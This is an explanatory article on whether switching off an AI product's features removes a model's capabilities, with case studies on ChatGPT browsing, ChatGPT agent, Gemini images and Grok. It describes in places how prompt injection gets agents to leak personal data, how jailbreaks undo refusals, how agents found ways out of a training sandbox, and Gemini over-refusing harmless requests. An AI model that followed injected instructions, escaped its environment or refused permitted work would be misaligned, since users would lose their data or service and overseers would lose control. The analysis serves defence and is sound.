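# Whether disabling an AI product feature removes the underlying model capability

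## What is switched off when a company disables an AI feature?

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The surrounding software includes the app people type in, their accounts, standing instructions for the model, connections to outside tools such as a search engine, and filters that block some questions and answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "AI system" for the combination of one or more models and the other components, such as a chat interface, that make them usable in practice.

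Companies sometimes withdraw one feature of an AI product, usually because it has caused a specific harm or looks likely to. OpenAI suspended web browsing in ChatGPT in 2023, and companies have since suspended image generation and individual voices. If the harm arises in a tool, removing that tool may be enough to prevent it, but a harm that comes from something the model learned in training can recur in any other product that runs on the same weights.

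### The path of a request

Suppose an office worker opens a chatbot through an employer's account and asks what the town council decided last night about a bus lane. The model finished training months ago, so its weights do not contain the answer.

Users enter their questions through an interface, either a website or an app. A company can remove the search button from this interface without changing anything behind it. Removing the button may not stop the searches. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for business and school customers, ChatGPT can start a search based on the question alone, without anyone selecting the search option.

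Next, the product's servers check the account. OpenAI lets workspace administrators turn web search off for everyone or for particular roles, and the setting holds even when a user explicitly asks for a search. Other features that depend on search, such as "deep research", may stop working too. In business plans from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, an owner must first enable web search for the organisation, and each member can then turn it on or off for a given chat. This kind of switch controls who gets the feature, so a colleague with a different role can still search using the same model. Companies also use account checks for more serious restrictions. In September 2026, shortly before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

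The software then places a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. A company could add a line telling the model not to search, or not to discuss some subject. This is about the quickest change available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, lists speed of updating as one benefit of supplying its rules on risky computer actions as written instructions. But an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and only in products that include it. Anthropic notes that updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to its API, which other programs use to send requests to the model.

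The text then reaches the model as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a score for every token that might come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A company can substitute a different model at this step. For example, when a request runs into the GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI lets the user retry it on a less capable model. Unless the company substitutes another model or trains this one further, the weights are the same for every user and every request.

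If the software lists a search tool for the model, the model can first respond to the bus-lane question with a structured request containing the tool's name and the search terms. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a second search. A company can therefore disable searching by leaving the tool off the list or by not running the searches the model requests. Either way, the model receives no web pages and can't find out what the council decided.

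A model keeps its skill at using a tool after the tool is removed. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain tools, including a browser and a command line, and reports that Claude handles these more reliably than customer-designed equivalents. The skill is stored in the model's weights, so it remains available to anyone who connects a replacement tool. Anthropic runs its own web search on its own servers and can stop it there, but most tool calls go to software that customers write and run themselves. A customer who lost Anthropic's search could connect another search engine.

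Some settings limit a feature without disabling it. In some restricted workspaces, OpenAI replaces live web searches with stored copies of web pages, which would probably be too old to cover a meeting held the night before.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how filters work for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Separate classification models check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity. A prompt that fails the check produces an error. When a reply fails, the model has already written the text, and the filter withholds all or part of it. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, with an error message about the failure, and the user receives whatever the model wrote. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers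 that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway, as well as systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. These catch more than a check on the finished text would, but like the other filters, they interrupt the model without retraining it.

Finally, the product displays the reply or reads it aloud. At this point, a company can remove the links, the pictures or the voice and leave every earlier step running.

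Most of these switches are outside the model's weights, and developers take this into account when they test their models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the system-level safeguards, to see how the model behaves by itself.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

People might naturally say that a chatbot with its search tool disabled "can no longer browse", but also that the model underneath still can. Both statements may be true, because "can" has more than one sense. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

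They identify the model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens into scores. They treat prompts, filters and the outside programs that act on the model's output as background conditions. In their running example, a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If an electrician cuts the lights and leaves the room badly lit, Kevin will make mistakes, but he still has the skill. Under their full definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions under which its attempts reliably succeed. Disabling a tool removes one such set of conditions but leaves the others available.

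Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X, so saying that a model "tried" does not commit anyone to the view that it has intentions. Under their test, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for X, and otherwise stay the same. A model that replies "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is probably adding. But if the user has first told it to reply "57" to everything, that answer is no evidence of addition, since the model would also reply "57" to 24 + 34. In their evaluation procedure, testers discard outputs that are not attempts. This presumably includes refusals, so a model's refusal to do something is very little evidence that it is unable to do it.

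Ability can also be defined more narrowly, for a single deployment. The evaluator then holds fixed whatever the developer holds fixed and varies only what users control, which is often just the wording of the prompt. In this sense, disabling search does take an ability away from the product.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes a similar distinction in different terms. It defines an "affordance" as a resource or opportunity to affect the world that a system has in its present setting, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Browsing the web may therefore be among a system's absolute capabilities even when it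 has no internet connection and cannot browse in its present setting. In the extreme case, a model sitting unused in storage can do nothing at present, but its absolute capabilities are intact.

They place reachable capabilities between the two. These include whatever a system could do after using its current affordances to obtain others. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find an online calculator. Reachable capabilities are easy to overlook when a company suspends a feature. If the company turns off web search but leaves on a tool that runs code with an internet connection, the model may still be able to access the web.

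The two accounts disagree about system prompts. Sharkey and colleagues ascribe capabilities to whole systems, including the system prompt. They would say that an operator who puts the manual for a piece of hacking software into the prompt gives the system an absolute capability that the model alone may lack. Harding and Sharadin would treat the manual as a background condition and say that the model could do the task all along, given the right text to read. Neither view is entirely satisfactory. It seems odd to credit the weights with the contents of a manual, but the same weights carry over from one product to the next, and anyone can paste in a manual. Harding and Sharadin themselves regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. For suspended features, a workable convention is that a capability is something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not any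 product offers it.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, supply a notation that makes the point compactly. They treat capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass is fragile while it stands unbroken on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write the probability of a behaviour *v* as

p(*v* | π, θ)

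where π stands for the relevant features of the context and θ for the properties of the system itself. They mention the availability of tools as one possible feature of the context. If θ describes the model, then disabling a tool changes π and leaves θ alone, whereas retraining changes θ. Both can bring the probability of a harmful output close to zero, and from the outside the results may look identical. They differ in what happens when someone changes π back.

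Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities. Capabilities show in how a model's behaviour varies with task difficulty, and propensities in how it varies with incentives, such as whether the request comes with a benevolent justification or whether anyone seems to be watching. Training a model to refuse mainly changes its propensities. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which usually declined to write offensive material but readily produced it once a user found a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusal.

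A capability can therefore exist without ever showing. A model might be able to produce a route for making a dangerous chemical even if no test that researchers could ethically run would reveal it. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring the model on harmless tasks of similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. They concede that finding the right similarity is the main scientific difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can establish that a system is able to do something but cannot conclusively establish that it is not. Repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt.

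### The restrictions available to a developer

A company that discovers a danger after release can do many things besides turn off a feature. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists twenty of them in five groups. The paper is an incident response plan from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and borrows much of its approach from cybersecurity. The last column below, which is not from the paper's list, gives the part of the product that each group of measures acts on.

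| Group in O'Brien and colleagues | Examples | What the measures change |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking some users; admitting only approved ones | Who can send requests |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, function calls, users or applications | How much use people can make of the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorter context windows (the text a model can take in at once); output filters; limits on autonomy; attempts to remove dangerous capabilities | Mostly the surrounding software; the weights only where the developer retrains |
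| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower versions of the model; limits on tools | Permitted uses and tools; the weights only in the narrower versions |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model | Whether the developer's copies run at all |

By a rough count, only three of the twenty measures alter or destroy a model's weights: trying to remove a capability, training the model further to produce narrower versions, and decommissioning it. The others affect access, the surrounding software or the power supply.

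Restricting how customers use a model can still be effective even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send each hour. Programs that run the model in a continuous loop, which used to hit the limit and stall, become practical, and someone uses them for a political destabilisation campaign. The company responds by lowering the limit again, which is sensible because the danger came from the volume of use.

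O'Brien and colleagues call suspending a browsing feature a tool use limit and class it under use cases. They group output filtering and the removal of dangerous capabilities under capability restrictions, although the two affect a model very differently. With output filtering, the model still writes the malware or the viral genome sequence, and other software tries to block it. Removal means changing the weights so that the model cannot write it. Their list of removal methods includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

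They qualify this in a footnote, writing that training on human feedback does not directly remove dangerous capabilities but steers a model away from dangerous outputs. They keep it on the list because it may be reasonable to group it with removal to the extent that it effectively takes the capability away from users. That grouping is reasonable for an incident team, which is concerned with the product's immediate outputs, but it is a poor guide to what the weights can still do. A determined user may find a prompt that undoes the steering, and someone with access to the weights can train the model in the opposite direction. How far other kinds of training remove capabilities is an empirical question.

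Almost everything on the list also depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say their scheme does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

### Capability removed, hazard contained, exposure narrowed

A suspension can leave matters in one of three states, and some invented cases from ordinary life may help to tell them apart.

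A capability is removed when the model's weights can no longer produce it, even after reasonable effort to bring it out. Suppose a plumbing firm has fine-tuned a small model on its old letters to customers (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a modest set of examples), and the firm's chatbot begins to recite customers' home addresses. The firm deletes this model, returns to the original, which never saw the letters, and fine-tunes it on copies with the addresses blanked out. A tester then spends a week trying ingenious prompts and some additional training, and gets no address. This effort is called elicitation. Without it, the only evidence of removal would be that the chatbot had stopped reciting addresses in ordinary use. But if the tester trained the new model on the firm's address book and it then recited addresses, this would not show that the weights held them before,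 because the training would have supplied them.

A hazard is contained when something the harm needs is missing on every route to the model (any app, website, API or downloaded copy through which it can be reached), even if the capability remains. Suppose a public library's chatbot emails borrowers about overdue books and sends some notices to the wrong people. The library closes the only mail account the chatbot could use. The model can still write notices, and would still address some to the wrong people, but none are sent. Containment can be quick and cheap, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, but it must cover every route. If the library's telephone assistant runs on the same model and has its own mail account, it can still send notices to the wrong people.

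Disabling a feature narrows exposure when it closes some routes to the harm and leaves others open. Suppose a supermarket's recipe assistant gives unsafe advice on bottling vegetables at home, and the supermarket removes the assistant from its phone app but keeps it on its website and the screens in its shops. Fewer people will see the advice, perhaps far fewer, but anyone who asks the assistant on the website will still get it in full. Real settings often leave routes open in this way. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, a help page for an AI assistant in office software, warns administrators that turning off web access may not block a connected tool. OpenAI's web search setting for a workspace does not apply to third-party GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT built by people outside the workspace.

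Showing removal requires testing the weights, while showing containment requires working out what the harm depends on and then checking each route for it. A company that has done neither can claim only to have narrowed exposure. Removal also does not guarantee containment. If a former contractor of the plumbing firm still has the old model on a laptop, the customers' addresses are still at risk even though the firm's new weights don't contain them.

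## When does switching off a tool remove the hazard?

On 3 July 2023 OpenAI disabled Browse with Bing, a feature that let ChatGPT search the web and read the pages it found, because it could reach paywalled articles. OpenAI had introduced the feature that spring as a beta for paying subscribers only. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* reports that many people had noticed the paywall problem the week before.

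Users could sometimes get the full text of a paywalled article just by giving ChatGPT its address and asking for it. OpenAI acknowledged this on a help page and wrote that it had disabled the browsing feature "out of an abundance of caution", as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI suspends ChatGPT browsing feature over alleged paywall bypass concerns* (2023). OpenAI did not explain in the notice how ChatGPT got the text. Some paywalls count visits and let new visitors read a few articles before they have to pay. SiliconANGLE mentions archive.today, a free archiving service that gets full articles by appearing to be a first-time visitor, and ChatGPT's browser may have got through in the same way.

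The browsing software fetched the page, and the model repeated its text. After the suspension, the model could still copy text that someone gave it, but it could no longer fetch pages. Without the browser, ChatGPT had only its training data, which ended in September 2021 according to the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online*. An article from June 2023 was therefore not in the weights, and no prompt could have extracted it from them. The model may have memorised passages of older articles during training, and disabling the browser would not remove those.

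OpenAI's models could still reach the live web in two ways. Subscribers could use plugins, programs from other companies that ChatGPT could call, and Microsoft's Bing Chat could search the web using GPT-4, as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*. The plugins seem to have allowed the same harm, since SiliconANGLE reported that some already delivered the same thing. Bing Chat is less clear, because the head of Bing had written on Twitter that it kept paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had flagged the page as paywalled, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content*.

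The suspension therefore did not remove a capability. If the hazard was that OpenAI's own browser would retrieve paywalled articles, the suspension contained it completely within a day. But the hazard seems better described as people getting such articles through a chatbot running on OpenAI's models, since a publisher loses the same sale either way. The suspension only narrowed that exposure, because people could still use the plugins.

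SiliconANGLE went further, complaining that the suspension was rather pointless because anyone could already read these articles for free through archive.today. That is a fair point about the total effect on publishers, which was probably small. It is less persuasive as a criticism of OpenAI, which was responsible for what its own product did and could end its part in the problem by switching the feature off.

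Subscribers lost browsing altogether during the suspension, including on the many pages that were free to read. One complained on OpenAI's forum that browsing was the reason for paying. Microsoft's filter avoided this loss but protected only publishers who had set the flag. OpenAI's remedy had the same weakness when it restored browsing on 27 September, twelve weeks later. The Reuters Institute reports that websites could now block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects their pages, and that several news publishers did so. Publishers that took no action were less protected than they had been during the suspension.

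### A theft that needs three things

In the paywall case, the model lacked only one thing, which a tool supplied. Other harms require several things at once, so a developer can choose which to remove.

An important example is the theft of personal data from people who use AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that reads web pages will read whatever is on them, including text written for the agent rather than its user. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes this attack, called prompt injection, as embedding malicious instructions in content that an agent processes, so that the agent follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge.

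Suppose someone asks an agent to find a garden shed. One shop's page contains a hidden line that tells visiting agents to look up the customer's home address and enter it in a form. For the theft to succeed, the agent needs access to private data (the address), exposure to untrusted text (the shop's page) and a way to send data out (the form). Without access to the address, the agent has nothing to enter. If it reads only pages that its user has vetted, it never reads the hidden line. If it cannot submit forms or send anything else, the address stays in the user's conversation.

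None of these measures makes the model harder to mislead. In a product with all three parts, the same model would be as likely as before to follow the hidden line.

A little algebra shows why this matters less than one might expect. Let *f* be the chance that the model follows a hidden instruction to steal data once it has read one. Let *d*, *u* and *c* stand for private data, untrusted text and a channel out, each equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing. The chance that a given attempt succeeds is then roughly

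*d* × *u* × *c* × *f*

Better training lowers *f*, but it has never reliably brought *f* to zero. Removing a part sets one of the other terms to zero, so the product of the terms is zero whatever the value of *f*.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives some values for *f*. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined a visual browser, a terminal to run code, and "connectors" to outside accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI trained the model specifically to resist prompt injection, then tested it without the product's other defences.

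| Test of the model alone | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions or theft attempts on artificial web pages, in a text browser | 99.5% | not reported |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions, in a visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisted theft of data that the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

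Operator was OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, and one version of it used the o3 model. The newer agent was better at ignoring stray instructions but slightly worse at protecting data. OpenAI warned that attacks on the newer agent could have more impact than attacks on earlier products because it had more tools available at the same time.

For the hardest kind of theft, *f* was about 0.33. This is not the success rate to expect against real users, because OpenAI drew the visual-browser tests from scenarios its testers had found while looking for weaknesses, and the finished product had further defences. But even at the 99.5% in the table's first row, five attempts in a thousand would get through, and an attacker who puts a page on the open web can expect many more than a thousand visits.

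As part of its response, OpenAI launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory turned off. Memory stores facts about a user from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that attackers would use injected instructions to steal them. Turning it off set *d* to zero for that one store of private data, but was not a judgement that memory was harmful in itself. OpenAI said it might revisit the decision.

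Switching off memory prevented theft from memory in this product for as long as it stayed off. Data could still be stolen elsewhere, because the agent could reach files through the connectors and any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI relied on other measures to protect these, including automated monitors and a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent in sensitive places, such as an email account, if the user stopped paying attention.

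OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before taking consequential actions. In tests it asked 91% of the time, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and every time before completing a financial transaction. These are good figures, but they measure the model's behaviour, which a hidden instruction is meant to change. Turning memory off, by contrast, did not depend on the model.

Developers can also restrict the channels through which data can leave. OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access so that it could do little more than download images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Such restrictions can leave part of the hazard in place. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that after OpenAI closed one channel out of ChatGPT in 2024, a web page could still plant false memories and a little information could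 still leak.

Switching off a tool helps only against harms that require that tool. OpenAI's system card describes several things that can go wrong with an agent, and they have different requirements.

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted text | Channel out, or another way to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page gets the agent to send off personal data | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The agent puts personal data into an online form by mistake | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
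| A web page gets the agent to do something the user did not want | Not always needed | Needed | Needed |
| A web page gets the agent to give the user a wrong answer | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Turning off memory does not protect the user who wanted a shed and was falsely told that the cheapest one was out of stock. The only way to prevent all the attacks in the table is to stop the agent from reading strangers' pages, but then it could not shop for a shed. Memory was presumably the feature this product could most easily do without.

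### How much a model can do without its tools

Removing a tool may do little to prevent some harms, because they depend mostly on what the model learned in training. One way to check is to give the model the same test with and without the tool.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. A page of notes on the results, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a score of 56.8% for the model alone and 64.7% when it could search the web, fetch pages and run code. The model therefore answered about 1,420 questions correctly without tools, and about 200 more with all of them.

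To compare results across tests, it helps to express what is left as a share of what was there before. Call this the retained share:

retained share = (score without the tool − chance) / (score with the tool − chance)

"Chance" is the score expected from guessing. A share of 1 means the tool made no difference, and a share of 0 means the model without the tool does no better than guessing.

Ignoring chance can badly overstate how much ability a model keeps without a tool. If a model scores 55% with the tool and 40% without it on a test with four options per question, dividing the second score by the first gives a retained share of 73%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model is 30 points above chance with the tool and 15 points above without it, a retained share of only 50%.

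For Claude Mythos Preview, the notes do not give a chance level. If it is zero, the calculation is

(56.8 − 0) / (64.7 − 0) = 0.88

Guessing would probably score slightly above zero. The retained share would be 0.87 if guessing scored 5% and 0.86 if it scored 10%, so uncertainty about the guessing score hardly matters here. Sampling error is larger, at about four percentage points in either direction for 2,500 questions, treating the two runs as independent.

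On this exam, then, the model would keep almost nine-tenths of its performance if a company removed all these tools, and it would still outscore some other models that have tools. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a table of published results, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 54.7% with tools, in an entry dated nine days after the one for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 Pro, from later the same month, scored 57.2% with tools, about the same as Claude Mythos Preview without them. As models improve, users may get more from a new model with a tool switched off than they did from an older model with the tool on.

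The 0.88 figure covers a bundle of tools, so it does not show what would happen if a company disabled search and kept the code runner. The model with tools also had more room to work, because software condensed its notes every 50,000 tokens and let it continue up to a total of three million. Some of the gain may have come from this longer effort rather than from the tools.

A model with a browser can sometimes find a test's answers online, which OpenAI calls contamination in the ChatGPT agent card. Where this matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI plots only the results of models that could not browse. Anthropic tried to prevent it on Humanity's Last Exam by blocking sources known to discuss the questions. It then had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up in such a source.

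Undetected contamination raises the score with the tool, which makes the retained share too low. If three of Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7 points had come from answers it simply found, the true share would be 0.92. Underestimating the share is dangerous because a company would think it had removed more capability than it had.

A test can underestimate what a model can do without tools if it doesn't bring out the model's best work. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or a longer run might improve them. Testers who take away a model's browser and change nothing else may be measuring a model that is poorly set up to work without one.

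Removing a tool can also reduce success on a long task much more than the average for single questions suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a project consists of ten independent steps, each as hard as a typical exam question, and that one wrong step ruins it. The chance of finishing without tools would then be 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 0.28, times the chance with them. Real projects rarely work quite like this, because people and agents notice mistakes and go back, but the retained share for single questions may still be a poor guide to longer work.

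How much switching off a tool removes depends mainly on the task. For example, when the Reuters Institute tried ChatGPT's restored browser in 2023, it got a concise summary of HS2, a British high-speed railway that politicians had argued over for years, with a link to a television station's explainer. In a new chat, ChatGPT answered the same question without browsing, and the summary was much more generic because the model could identify the project but not supply the details.

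Questions about obscure facts should depend more on the browser. According to the ChatGPT agent card, o3 with browsing correctly answered 95.4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, which was better than o3 did without browsing. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, depends even more on the browser because it is built from facts that are hard to find online. A model without a browser can do little there except guess or rely on what it happens to remember.

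The retained share is effectively zero for the text of a paywalled article published this morning, but the same model could keep 88% of its score on an expert exam. Only the first figure would be relevant to a publisher. For a hazard that consists of expert advice, such as help with making a poison, the exam may be the better guide, and disabling the browser would probably leave most of the danger in place. A company therefore needs to measure the retained share on the harmful task itself, or on a harmless one that closely resembles it.

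### One tool in place of another

Even a retained share of zero lasts only while the model has no substitute for the missing tool. If a product loses its browser but keeps a code runner with an open internet connection, it loses little more than convenience. The model could still retrieve the text of an ordinary article, although the code runner may be slower and may struggle with pages that require clicking.

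OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent's terminal to defend against prompt injection. The restrictions also prevented the terminal from being used as a second, less supervised browser. If OpenAI had later needed to suspend the visual browser, the terminal could not have replaced most of its functions.

Substitution complicates the picture of a theft with three parts, because a product usually has several ways to supply each part. For ChatGPT agent, leaving the conversation itself aside, one could write the conditions roughly like this:

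(memory **or** connectors **or** logged-in websites) **and** (web pages **or** shared documents) **and** (browser **or** terminal)

The theft requires at least one available item from each bracketed set, so to prevent it the developer must remove every item in one set. Turning off memory removed one of the three items in the first set, and restricting the terminal largely removed one of the two in the last. Each measure made some attacks impossible and others harder, but every set still had at least one available item, so the agent still needed its monitors and its training.

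This also explains why adding a feature can unintentionally undo an earlier suspension. Suppose an office assistant's only access to private data is through an address book, which its maker disconnects after a scare. The assistant can no longer reach private data, so the staff are safe from this kind of theft. Six months later, another team adds a calendar with the names and phone numbers of everyone who has a meeting, and the hazard returns even though the address book is still disconnected.

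People can also do a disabled tool's job themselves. During the summer of 2023, a ChatGPT subscriber could get an article from archive.today, paste it into the chat and ask for a summary. This hardly matters for paywalls, since the reader already has the article by then. It matters more when the model provides the valuable part, for example if it is good at spotting weaknesses in computer code. Disabling its access to code repositories would limit the scale of the harm by stopping it from working through thousands of projects unattended, but anyone could still paste in one file at a time and ask it to look for weaknesses.

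Tools can also make up for gaps in the weights. For example, if developers filter certain knowledge out of a model's training data, the model can still find it through search. A test of disabling one tool should therefore leave all the product's other tools on. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without any tools, but it would probably score higher if Anthropic disabled only search, because it could still run code.

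Blocking every substitute is hard even for a developer that controls the whole environment. In October 2026, after one of its models had briefly reached the live web, OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models onto what Mehrotra (2026), in *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline*, calls a simulated internet. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reported that AI agents it had set to attack the barriers had found new paths to the internet.

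## When does the fault lie in the instructions or packaging around the model?

A product with working tools and a sound model can still cause harm if the company gives the model bad instructions or presents its output misleadingly. The company can then correct the instructions or presentation and keep the model in use. The cause is often hard to establish, since the same bad output could come from the instructions or packaging, from the model's weights, or from both.

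### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. The feature soon produced historically inaccurate images. McKay reported in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that it showed people of various races when users asked for Viking warriors or America's founding fathers, and Quartz mentions racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people.

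Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) explains that the Gemini chatbot added its own interpretation to each request and sent the result to Imagen 2, a separate image model. Imagen 2 therefore drew the pictures from Gemini's text rather than the user's.

This arrangement can produce a historical error even if the image model does its job perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a Viking longship and its crew, and the chatbot has standing instructions to vary the ethnicity of people in pictures. It might pass on a request for a longship with a South Asian and Indigenous American crew, and the image model would draw one. Had the user typed that longer description, the picture would be correct. In symbols, if *r* is the rewriting step and *g* is the image model, a user who types *u* receives

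*g*(*r*(*u*))

The picture can match the rewritten prompt *r*(*u*) in every detail and still be a poor answer to the user's prompt *u*. Sending *u* straight to the image model *g* would avoid the error without changing the model.

Image models pick up stereotypes in training, which gives companies a reason to rewrite requests. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of the image model Stable Diffusion, whose pictures showed White men running companies and hardly any women as doctors, lawyers or judges. In 2022 OpenAI introduced a correction for its own image generator, DALL·E, which it applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". That rule makes sense for "firefighter", but "founding father" does not specify a race either, and a rule based only on the prompt's wording will treat the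 two alike.

Google admitted to a mistake of roughly this kind the day after the pause, in a post by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president (Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Raghavan added that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests. The post also described the Gemini app as separate from "our underlying AI models".

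Raghavan did not say that Google rewrote users' prompts. "Tuning" could mean a change to the standing instructions, but it often means fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The excessive caution also sounds like a property of a model, though he did not say which one. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the account a "partial explanation". Google declined to answer questions from The Washington Post for *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024).

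Outsiders inferred that users' prompts were being rewritten. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that one possible cause was that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, mentions someone who claimed to have got Gemini to describe how it inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Chatbots can make up such descriptions, so this is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence came from Peter Gostev, an AI specialist who, according to McKay, had published a way of extracting Gemini's image instructions about two weeks before the pause. Before there was much of a scandal, Gostev observed that the rewritten prompts explicitly mentioned different ethnicities.

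If the rewriting was the cause, it must have been inconsistent, because shortly before the pause a Post reporter asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and got White people each time.

Google also took much longer to fix the feature than a faulty instruction would seem to require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore it within a few weeks, according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. In mid-May, Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn’t fixed Gemini’s biased image generator* (2024) reported that the problem remained. Images of people began to return only in late August, first for paying users in English. Deleting an instruction takes minutes, but deleting this one would presumably have brought back the stereotypes it was meant to correct. Google needed a product that could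 distinguish requests for generic people, such as a firefighter, from requests for historical figures, such as a founding father. By August it had a newer image model, Imagen 3, and had also made what it called technical improvements to the product. Because both had changed, it is impossible to tell from the better pictures whether the model or the product around it had been at fault.

Google also offered Imagen to outside developers through its cloud service, and it is unclear whether they could still generate people during the pause. Raghavan announced the pause for Gemini and did not mention developers. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a setting that controls whether the model may generate people and faces, but the page is undated, so it does not show what was available between February and August 2024.

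The answer matters less if the outsiders were right that the fault lay in Gemini's rewriting of prompts. A developer who sent prompts straight to Imagen would have bypassed that rewriting, so Google could have contained this particular hazard without cutting off developers' access, though those developers might have seen the old stereotypes instead. If the fault was in Imagen's weights, every product built on Imagen would have had it, and a pause in one app would only have reduced exposure.

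### Grok's posts in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a far more specific diagnosis of its own failure. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI paused its replies that evening.

xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that feeds into the bot. It added that this was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives more of the detail. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update added a set of old instructions that xAI had already retired, and they stayed live for 16 hours. The timing holds up. Sixteen hours from then is 6 p.m. Eastern time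 on 8 July, which is about when Grok's account began to disown the posts, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

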